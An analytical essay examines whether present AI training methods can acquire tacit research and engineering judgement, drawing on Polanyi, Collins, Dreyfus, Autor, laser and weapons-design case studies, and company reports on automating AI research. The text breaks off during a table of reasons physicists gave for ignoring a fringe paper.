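# Whether machines can learn experienced judgement: tacit knowledge, community immersion and the missing reward signal

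## The argument that experienced judgement cannot be learned from data

Researchers and engineers often have to choose among several sensible options before anyone can check which is best. For example, a doctoral supervisor in battery chemistry might have one new student and three possible projects on solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in a lithium battery. The student could try to raise the conductivity of a familiar family of compounds, find out why the electrolyte degrades where it touches the electrode, or look for a way to make it in a factory. Any of these would yield a thesis. The supervisor picks the degradation project and, when the student asks why, says that the conductivity work feels crowded and the manufacturing question is not ripe yet.

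A software team faces a similar choice when it plans a new ordering system. It can build one large program around one database, or a dozen small services that pass messages to each other. Both designs would work at first, but years later they would differ in how hard the system is to change. *SAKE* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know about software architecture, describes such decisions as early ones with consequences that are costly and difficult to reverse. The team's senior engineer wants the single program, mostly because she has watched two teams of this size struggle with small services.

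Both are open-ended judgement calls, choices among plausible options made before anyone can check which is best. In science, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing is called research taste. Much of the knowledge the supervisor and the engineer rely on is tacit, meaning that it guides what they do but they have not put it into words, or cannot fully do so. Some researchers, engineers and investors argue that present methods of training AI systems cannot produce this kind of judgement. Their argument depends on a distinction between choosing work and carrying it out, and on how language models learn.

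### Choosing and executing

Once the supervisor has chosen, the student prepares samples, measures them and writes up the results. The student can do this well or badly whether or not the choice was good. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same division in the careers of the company's staff. New employees fix a fault that someone else has specified, such as a broken export button. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

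Anthropic reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. In one of its recurring tests, a model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world gains, since they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. The test also measures only execution, because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance.

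In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper about the natural sciences, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call problem selection "categorically different from problem solving". Selecting a problem means weighing its theoretical significance against its tractability, the needs of the field and the available resources, which they say resists formal specification. Their example is MatterGen, an AI system that can propose inorganic materials with whatever property the user specifies. Chemists decide whether to specify conductivity, stability at the interface or ease of manufacture before they run it.

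The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because carrying out a project involves many small choices, such as which run to repeat and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such next steps. Choices can concern anything from the next hour's work to the next five years', and evidence about choices at one scale may not apply at another.

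### What a language model gains from each stage of training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Pretraining sets the billions of internal numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers run a very large body of text through the model, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that came next more probable. The procedure doesn't label passages as true or wise. But predicting a chemistry paper well requires a good deal of chemistry, so the model learns facts, standard methods and the way experts argue on paper. It learns all of this from writing. If every chemist in a subfield knows that a certain recipe gives impure samples, but none of them has ever written anything that reflects it, the model cannot learn it from pretraining.

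Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples paired with the desired output. A developer who wants a model to answer questions collects thousands of questions with good answers and adjusts the model until it produces answers like them. The output can also be a single label. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short description of a research idea and label it with the standing of the journal that had published the resulting article. For management research, they used 4,479 pairs of descriptions and labels. A model trained this way learns to map one kind of input to one kind of output without anyone having to state the rule. However, someone must already have the desired outputs, and the model learns to reproduce them whether or not they are right.

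Reinforcement learning does not need examples of the desired output. The model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore find methods that nobody showed it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that the results of RLSlow, a 2023 OpenAI project, convinced him that such training would scale and would let pretrained models form their own chains of thought. The quality of the score limits how much the model can gain. The most reliable scores are verifiable rewards, which are computed automatically, for example by comparing an answer with a known one, testing whether code runs correctly, or using a proof checker. Where no such check exists, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, or have a language model grade answers against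 a rubric, a written list of criteria.

### The argument in numbered form

An undated blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, gives nearly the whole argument in one short passage. Its author held this view until Anthropic's article changed his mind. Stated in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Much of what guides good open-ended judgement calls is tacit, and so is missing from the text on which models train.
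2. People acquire it by taking part in a community of researchers or engineers for years.
3. Open-ended judgement calls return no prompt and reliable verdict that could serve as a training score.
4. No substitute signal, such as ratings, rubrics or citation counts, carries the same information.

Therefore present training methods cannot produce this judgement.

The argument depends on all its premises. A machine could learn without written advice if it could tell which attempts succeed. A program can learn a board game this way, because the rules determine who has won and it can play millions of games. Without such verdicts, a machine could still pick up the experts' knowledge in pretraining if they had written it down. The learner seems to have nothing to learn from only when both the text and the verdicts are missing, and premise 4 must then rule out every substitute for them.

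Bisht and colleagues describe in detail the laboratory knowledge that goes unwritten. Experienced chemists know which reagents vary between suppliers, which published recipes need an adjustment that the paper omits, and which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample instead of the material. Journals also favour positive results, so a family of compounds that several groups tried and dropped may never appear in print as a failure. In software, the missing knowledge is mostly the reasons for a design. *Code Digital Twin* (2025), a proposal for supplying language models with such knowledge, places these reasons in developers' experience and informal notes, outside the code, and *SAKE* adds that they typically disappear when the architects leave. Knowledge can be unwritten because nobody bothered to record it or because nobody could put it into words, and the two cases present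 very different obstacles for a machine.

The claim about communities owes most to the sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists working on gravitational waves. He once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent praised its text, equations and figures, but the physicists still declined to follow it up. They mentioned its style, the unfamiliar journal and author, and a line of attack they considered outdated. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists learn to make such judgements during apprenticeship, mostly through talk inside small, closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to that talk. Collins calls what the group shares collective tacit knowledge, meaning tacit knowledge that belongs to a social group and that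 people acquire by taking part in its life. He and Thorne limit the claim to current models and allow that a later system might sit in on the conversation.

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) applies this argument to social science. A researcher can use a model to draft a competent research agenda on residential segregation, but not to find out whether the leading scholars consider the angle stale or which kind of argument a particular editor favours. People learn these things from years of conference conversations and rejected papers.

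Bisht and colleagues compare how long researchers in different fields wait to find out that they were wrong. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months and give a result that needs interpreting. These are the delays in testing a single candidate, and finding out whether the project was a good choice takes even longer. Amy Tam, an investor at Bloomberg Beta, applied a similar argument to business in a March 2026 essay with two co-authors from the company Quadrillion. According to *Ingest*, an online summary of the essay, she argues that tests and specifications allow reinforcement learning to automate engineering, whereas research has no such ground truth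 and no public record of its successes and failures. *Ingest* also notes that Quadrillion appears to sell research tools, which gives the co-authors a stake in the thesis.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it has to rule out training signals that people have yet to try. The blog post says that, in practice, reward models that score each step of a solution often fail, and language models acting as judges drift towards middling scores. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the premise more exactly in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They divide a community's preference for one text over another into a part that a program can check, a part that a rubric can describe, a shared remainder that neither captures, and noise. In these terms, the premise is that the remainder is substantial and that no training signal reaches it. They report such a remainder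 in every field they studied, but they decline to equate it with tacit knowledge. They also estimate its size by training a model directly on people's choices, and this model captures some of what the rubrics miss.

Gong and colleagues dispute only premise 4, which shows how much can depend on it. They agree that no oracle tells scientists which untested ideas deserve attention, and they treat the judgement involved as a textbook case of collective tacit knowledge. But they think a field's publication decisions do carry a usable signal.

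### The premise that usually goes unstated

This argument also depends on experts having a reliable skill to capture. If the supervisor's choices are no better than random, a machine that fails to imitate them has missed nothing. A good record would not by itself prove the skill, because a well-known supervisor attracts able students and money, which can make a mediocre choice succeed.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If open-ended choices get no feedback that is both prompt and reliable, then supervisors never got any either, which raises the question of how they became good at choosing and how anyone found out that they were. Premise 2 suggests a reply, which is that novices learn from the reactions of experienced colleagues and don't have to wait to see how their choices turn out. But a community can pass on a fashion as faithfully as a skill, so the reply leaves open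 how the group became good at choosing and how anyone could tell that it had.

### Why the argument matters for automated research

The expectation that choosing will be the last part of research to be automated predates today's systems. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. All of them expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen classed high-level planning as work that takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports a similar division of work from a focus group of software architects. Participants let AI write their decision records, the short files in which a team notes what it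 decided, but insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind the decision.

When most of a process speeds up, even a small part that doesn't can limit the whole. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of a laboratory's effort and that models make the other 95% twenty times faster. Research then speeds up about tenfold. Even if the models made that 95% instantaneous, the speedup could not exceed twentyfold as long as people set directions at their old pace.

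OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a company partway along this path. Its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning made up very little of the text its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability, because it depends partly on what researchers chose to delegate, and a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it.

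Anthropic treats the argument as the natural objection to its own forecasts. It replies that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. In its view, research would therefore keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste, with each person directing far more work than before. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the ability to choose which problems to work on, but it thinks progress is unlikely to stall for lack of that ability.

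## Kinds of tacit knowledge and which of them examples can teach

People can use knowledge they never state and still leave plenty of evidence of it in text. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Few could give the rule, but any large body of English text is full of examples of it. The first premise is that much of what guides an experienced researcher is tacit and so is missing from the text on which models train, but tacit knowledge isn't always missing from text. Whether a machine can learn a piece of it depends on why nobody has stated it and what traces people leave when they use it.

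### Polanyi on knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), describes how the British police tried to get round this difficulty by having witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of different eyes, lips, chins and other features. The picture still served only as one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking.

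Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing. A batsman attends to the ball (focal knowing) and relies on his feel for the bat (subsidiary knowing). If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot say what they are relying on, and they cannot rely on a detail in this way while giving it their full attention. If the battery supervisor's judgement works like this, "the conductivity work feels crowded" may poorly describe what produced that judgement.

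People can still sometimes find out how a skill works. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in swimming, and Polanyi himself wrote down the rule for balancing a bicycle. A cyclist moving at speed *v* who starts to fall at a small angle *a* must steer towards the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

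Polanyi also describes how people teach such knowledge. A textbook list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. The teacher points to instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common, which the teacher cannot put into words. So examples are already the normal way to teach people tacit knowledge, and the question for machine learning is whether a statistical procedure can also find what they have in common.

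Some of Polanyi's evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly identify them when asked. Hefferline and his collaborators found that a person could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The subjects in both experiments could not state what they had learned, but they had an immediate and consistent signal to learn from, which a supervisor choosing between thesis projects does not get.

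### Collins's three kinds

Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Collins divides it into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), according to what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or may not have noticed that it matters. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of laser that worked only if one electrical lead was short. Builders who had learned from a group with a working laser copied the position of a heavy component, which happened to keep the lead short. Physicists only later came to describe the difference in terms of inductance. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins calls the relational kind the key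 to separating the three kinds. Once we set aside what people could describe but haven't, we can ask what stops them from describing the rest.

Relational knowledge should be the easiest kind to give a machine, since people can write it down. But the written record is never complete. Collins and Thorne point out that new practices keep appearing at the research front, where people talk about them before they publish anything. A model trained on the literature would therefore lag behind the front even if every laboratory eventually wrote down its practices.

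Somatic tacit knowledge is what we can do with our bodies without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that the physics of balancing can be fully explained, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that the obstacle is structural, so no amount of extra recording or computing power would turn the skill into written rules. *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins blurs the difference between a process in the world and somebody's knowledge of it. A physicist who writes down the equation for balance has explained the cycling, but she may not have stated what the cyclist knows. I don't think this dispute needs to be settled for a machine to learn a skill, because it can do so without ever writing out the rules.

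Collins's examples of collective tacit knowledge include the rules of language. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins compares the brains in a society to the neurons in a single brain. On this view, individuals are parasites on what the group knows. Cycling involves collective as well as somatic tacit knowledge, because a cyclist in traffic has to know what other road users expect, and the right way to ride changes with the group's habits.

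Language models follow the rules of language fluently, and they learned them from text in which people rarely state them. This counts against the view that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne accept much of this. They say that neural networks have succeeded because they come much closer than earlier AI to embedding themselves in human societies, and they criticise what is still missing. So knowledge is not beyond a machine's reach just because a group holds it tacitly. It matters whether the group uses that knowledge in public, as it does with language, or in private conversation.

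### Actions that change with their context

In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1998) divide intentional actions into two basic types. A person or a machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, by repeating the same behaviour. A polimorphic action has to take different forms in different social situations. A greeting is polimorphic because the words and gestures that please an old friend could strike a stranger as hostile or mad.

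Collins and two colleagues argued in *Ways of Going On*, an analysis of medical skill, that people can master polimorphic actions only through socialisation and that machines cannot mimic them. Machines can mimic some mimeomorphic actions, but others are too complicated to mechanise. The paper warns against confusing failures caused by this complexity with failures caused by a lack of socialisation. If a robot cannot tie a surgical knot, for example, the movement may be too physically difficult, in which case the failure would not show whether surgery depends on social understanding.

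Choosing a research direction is polimorphic. The same thesis proposal can be a good idea one year and stale five years later, or suit one laboratory and waste another's time. A machine that always gave the same answer would fail at this, but a language model's answer depends on its prompt. Given a description of the people involved, it will write a different greeting to a bereaved colleague than to an old friend. At least for written exchanges, the claim that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions now looks too strong.

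Collins's position has shifted in emphasis, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises its earlier stages. In 1990 he argued that expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had supplied, could not hold knowledge that exists in social practice. In 2018 he allowed that deep learning was good at recognising patterns from precedents but denied that it acquired social understanding. With Thorne, he now emphasises what the machines have been exposed to, which can change.

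### Dreyfus's case against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that rules cannot capture human know-how. He and his brother Stuart developed a five-stage account of how adults acquire a skill. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) says the novice's instructor breaks the task into features that a beginner can recognise without knowing the context. For example, a learner driver might get a rule about the speed at which to change gear.

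The later stages depend less and less on such rules. In a 1998 lecture, Hubert Dreyfus illustrated these stages with driving and chess. At the third stage, a driver leaving a motorway attends to the road surface and ignores the passengers' comfort. At the fourth, the driver feels "by the seat of your pants" that the car is going too fast, but still has to work out part of the response. Experts, at the fifth stage, respond immediately, without working out what to do.

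If this is right, an engineer who interviews experts and turns their answers into rules will get something like the competence of an advanced learner, because the experts will recite rules they once learned and no longer use. This was a serious objection to the expert systems of the 1980s. But it relies heavily on what expertise feels like to the expert, who could be following rules unconsciously. The shock experiments Polanyi described show how little people may know about what guides their own responses.

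The objection also applies more narrowly than people sometimes suppose. A neural network runs on explicit instructions, but these cover only how to multiply numbers and adjust them after an error, and contain nothing about driving or chess. In discussing neural networks, the Dreyfus brothers themselves recommended improving a machine's expertise by giving it better access to the relevant aspects of a domain, so that it could learn from experience, rather than by developing better theories of the domain.

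### Polanyi's paradox and the reply from examples

The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used Polanyi's observation to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers have to spell out every step of a task, so they cannot automate one they understand only tacitly. Autor calls this constraint Polanyi's paradox. His examples include breaking an egg over a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

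He describes two ways round it. One is to change the environment so that a machine needs less judgement. Warehouse robots made by Kiva Systems, for example, could not pick goods off a shelf, so they carried whole shelves to people who could. The equivalent in research would be to make experiments so cheap that the battery supervisor could start all three projects and drop two after six months. Collins and Thorne say some fields, which they call hypernormal sciences, already come close to this. Their example is molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there.

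Machine learning is the other way around the paradox. Autor gives the example of programming a computer to recognise a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back excludes many chairs, but making the back optional lets in tables. A learning algorithm instead infers from a large set of labelled pictures which features make the label "chair" more likely, so nobody has to define a chair. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) similarly describe AI in general as copying actions and implicit rules inferred from patterns in data. Autor adds that the resulting program cannot provide its programmers with the reasons for its decisions, much as experts struggle to explain theirs.

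Philosophers disagree about whether such a program has tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who denied that neural networks could. Davies required that we can describe the system's internal states in terms of what they mean, that those states have a structure that drives the processing, and that one common mechanism explains all the cases that fall under a rule. The last condition excludes a lookup table that pairs France with Paris and Italy with Rome, because each answer has a separate cause. Budding argues that features of the models' architecture allow them to meet all three conditions, but this does not show which tacit knowledge they have acquired.

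The standard demonstrations of the reply are face recognition and the board game Go. Developers train face-recognition systems on photographs labelled with the person's identity, and the systems work without anyone having explained how people recognise faces. Go masters often justify a move by saying that it has good shape. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games.

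### What the reply proves

In the simplest case, an example is a pair: a situation *x* that an expert faced and the judgement *y* that the expert made. Given *n* such pairs, training searches for a function *f* that makes the average disagreement small:

(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the expert's. The formula does not include the expert's reasons, so the model can learn just as well from an expert who cannot give any. Premise 1 therefore fails as an inference, since "experts cannot state it" does not imply "machines cannot learn it".

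But the formula does need the pairs. If a judgement left no record, there is no *y*. The situation is just as important and easier to overlook. Suppose the supervisor chose the degradation project partly because the student was patient and a rival group had just lost its best microscopist. The thesis that appears four years later mentions neither fact, nor the two projects the supervisor turned down. Training a model on thesis titles therefore gives it people's choices but almost no information about the alternatives they had.

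The standard demonstrations, face recognition and Go, avoid these problems. A photograph contains most of what a person would use to recognise the face in it, and a Go board shows the whole position. Both tasks also have an answer that doesn't depend on taste. The label on the photograph is right or wrong, and the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas in research the label is often another expert's opinion. AlphaGo Zero learned from who won its games, so it doesn't support the claim that examples of human judgement are enough.

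Autor also reports a doubt that machine learning might only get things right on average and miss the most important exceptions. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, and people rule out that it is one by thinking about what it would be like to sit on. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2014, but the worry is still reasonable for research. A research direction that transforms a field may at first look very like the many odd proposals that led nowhere. A model could agree with experienced researchers about nearly every ordinary project and still have learned little about these exceptions.

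### Four hard cases

Recognising a face fits the somatic kind best, because we have too little access to our own brains to describe how we do it. That doesn't stop a machine from learning to do it from labelled photographs. Reading the mood in a face, another of Polanyi's examples, is harder because a smile may mean different things at a funeral and at a wedding, so the learner needs examples that include the occasion.

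Collins divides riding a bicycle into balancing and riding through traffic. An engineer can program the balancing from physics, or let a machine learn it by trial and error, because a fall shows at once that an attempt has failed. Riding through traffic is polimorphic and depends on local custom. Text records little of it but cameras can record a lot, so a model trained on film of junctions would be much better placed to learn it than one that had read every book about cycling.

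Judging that a proof strategy is promising draws on more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Some of it is relational, as when a specialist knows that a certain method always fails on a certain class of problems and could say so if asked. Some of it resembles recognising a face. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi connects scientific discovery with the perception of wholes, in which the parts look different once we see what they belong to. Published proofs give examples of strategies that worked, but most failed attempts are never published. A machine can make up for some of this by trying many strategies and using a proof assistant to check the results. It would learn which strategies tend to lead to a proof that it can find. But mathematicians also call a strategy promising when it fails in an instructive way, and they have views about which theorems are worth proving, and a proof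 assistant can't check either of these judgements.

The best case for collective tacit knowledge is knowing which papers to ignore. Collins listed eight reasons why the gravitational-wave physicists he studied disregarded a paper he sent them. Several concern facts that a database could hold, such as the author's slight record or a closed circle of authors citing one another. Collins and Thorne admit that someone could build an index of self-citation, but they doubt that anyone could say what the limit should be, and they wonder whether their own article, which cites Collins many times, would pass. They also concede that a model might happen to learn similar criteria from written sources alone, because fringe journals and unorthodox designs are rare in the literature.

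They reply that such statistical criteria would rule out every radical innovation. The physicists knew they might be missing "an unknown Einstein", and they had once considered Joe Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. This objection is fair against a filter that rejects whatever is rare, but it has less force against a model that also considers who is making the claim. Weber had earned the physicists' respect, which was part of why they considered his.

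The lack of examples is a bigger difficulty. A physicist who puts a paper aside after reading the abstract normally writes nothing about it. Missing citations are a poor substitute, because according to Collins and Thorne most published papers, including respectable ones, are hardly ever cited. Collins had to create the record himself by sending out the paper and asking for reasons. A field could do this on a larger scale if its members agreed to note which new papers they skipped and why. But such a log would still omit the first item on Collins's list, which none of the physicists mentioned: their training had taught them which journals to read, so they would never have seen most papers of this kind.

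## How years inside a community form a researcher's or engineer's judgement

Premise 2 is that people acquire judgement by taking part in a community for years, as the gravitational-wave physicists did when they learned which journals to read. Most of the evidence comes from sociologists who interviewed scientists about how they learned their work. It concerns what newcomers learn from other people that they cannot learn from documents, and whether learning it takes years of membership.

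### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build this device, the TEA laser, spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later extended his interviews to the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. The laser suited his purpose because he could tell whether a group had learned to build one by whether theirs worked.

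Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had someone spend time working there. Their contact also had to be someone who had built one. Respondents twice described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

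Some of the gaps in the written instructions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask. But the builders couldn't have written complete instructions anyway, because they did not know everything that mattered. The short electrical lead is one example. Another is the inductance of a transformer, which people thought insignificant at the time but which turned out to be crucial to one group's success. One of the laser's developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

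Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a particular curved profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimated that talking to its neighbours could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. An experienced builder therefore also knows which parts of a specification to ignore.

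Collins's study is good evidence that scientists need contact with each other, but weaker evidence that they need years of it. Only four of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped involved a long stay, and the rest relied on visits and calls. But the visitors were already working physicists, and the number of visits they needed depended partly on their existing expertise. They also had to be on good terms with people who had the know-how. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who had something to offer in return, and one contact came about because a scientist had been best man at a wedding.

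Collins warned that he had chosen a field unusually favourable to his thesis because it was new and experimental. The study is also about carrying out a project that someone had already chosen. A builder who left out something important learned of the mistake when the laser didn't work, but the battery supervisor has no such test of her choice.

### Designing weapons with few tests

Nuclear weapons designers are closer to the supervisor's position, because they often had to make decisions that no experiment could settle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing these weapons depends on knowledge that exists in people rather than in documents. They draw on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of the weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines*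 (1996).

The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. One interviewee said these programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Test explosions were expensive and politically sensitive, so the designers ran few of them. The tests also gave limited information, because instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it working. Designers could measure the total energy released, but several models of what had happened inside might fit the same figure. They needed judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, dealt with 150 to 200 queries a month about such defects for each weapon system.

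Interviewees said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers worked alongside senior designers, who checked how they interpreted simulations and test results. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic" to write down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that this judgement would fade if designers stopped practising it and trained no successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, the diagrams and reports would still exist, but a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them rather than copy them. Nobody has observed such a gap, so they look at countries that tried to copy another country's bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's example, and still took about four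 years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain took five years even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven design from China and needed several years to master it.

These delays have other explanations too. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry, and Britain had fewer resources for producing the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge some evidence against a strong version of their thesis. Later nuclear powers all seem to have succeeded in their first tests, generally without much personal contact with earlier teams. Some of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were resisting a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of their experience. That experience matters most for modern weapons designed close to the point of failure,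 and simpler designs tolerate more error.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American government test of how far outsiders could get without contact with weapons specialists. Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. Their success shows that trained physicists can replace much of a specialist community's knowledge with public sources and hard work. But they only had to design the bomb on paper, not cast explosives without bubbles or judge a scratched part, and all three had already served an apprenticeship in physics.

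Senior designers at the weapons laboratories had seen their own predictions fail in test explosions, and they passed on what they had learned. Their example therefore doesn't show how well a community passes on judgement that nobody ever tests. A supervisor who has watched twenty projects run their course has had similar feedback, but she never sees what would have happened if the students had taken the other projects.

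### Talking like a physicist

People who join a field normally learn to talk about the work and to do it at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these forms their judgement. Collins separated the two with the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People acquire it through long periods of conversation with practitioners. Collins himself has this expertise in physics, although he has never worked as a physicist.

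Collins measured this fluency with the imitation game, a version of Alan Turing's test in which all the players are human. A judge from the field asks a real member and someone pretending to be one the same questions, then tries to tell from the answers which is which. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that Collins has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. *Nature* reported one of these tests in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges".

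If a sociologist can learn to talk like a physicist without building a detector, then a machine's lack of hands doesn't rule out its learning to do so. But the test measures how well someone answers other people's questions, not how well they choose a research project. Collins and Thorne also report that, although Collins had demonstrated his understanding of the field, something was missing when he tried to make the judgements that the physicists made. They think he lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that the others had completed before they specialised. This is one man's assessment of himself, but it counts against the idea that anyone who spends long enough in the right conversations will acquire the group's judgement.

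Collins and his colleagues also tested a panel of ordinary language models with some specialist questions. They told the models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the event.

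A physicist would have objected to both points immediately, but neither objection depends on private knowledge. The frequency at which two such bodies finish spiralling together is roughly 4,400 hertz divided by their combined mass in solar masses. For 1,010 solar masses this is about 4 hertz, which is too low for LIGO. The models had been asked to write a paper, not to check a claim, and they failed to use published physics that was available to them. That is a serious weakness in a research assistant, but access to the physicists' conversations might not fix it.

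### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

We can examine what a community supplies more directly through the eight reasons given for ignoring the fringe paper. The first is Collins's explanation, and the other seven came from the physicists. For each reason, the table lists what a machine could get from public data and what it would still lack.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | What public data could supply | What would be missing |
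|---|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | The journals that the field's theses and articles cite | What people saw and chose not to read |
| Tacit aspects of its style | Large collections of mainstream and fringe papers to compare | Help with fringe authors who write like mainstream ones |
| They had never heard of the journal | Citations between journals | Very little |
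| They had never heard of the author | Publication records and conference programmes | Reputations that people discuss only in private |
| They had never come across this article or a similar one by the author | A search of the author's work | A rule for what counts as similar |
| The author had little record of scientific accomplishment | Publications, citations and prizes | Contributions that colleagues know about but no record credits |
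| The journal and paper drew on a closed circle of authors and citations | The network of citations | A rule for how closed is too closed |
| It was a typical anti-relativity paper, and that dispute was over | Decades of articles on both sides | Disputes that have ended in conversation but not yet in print |

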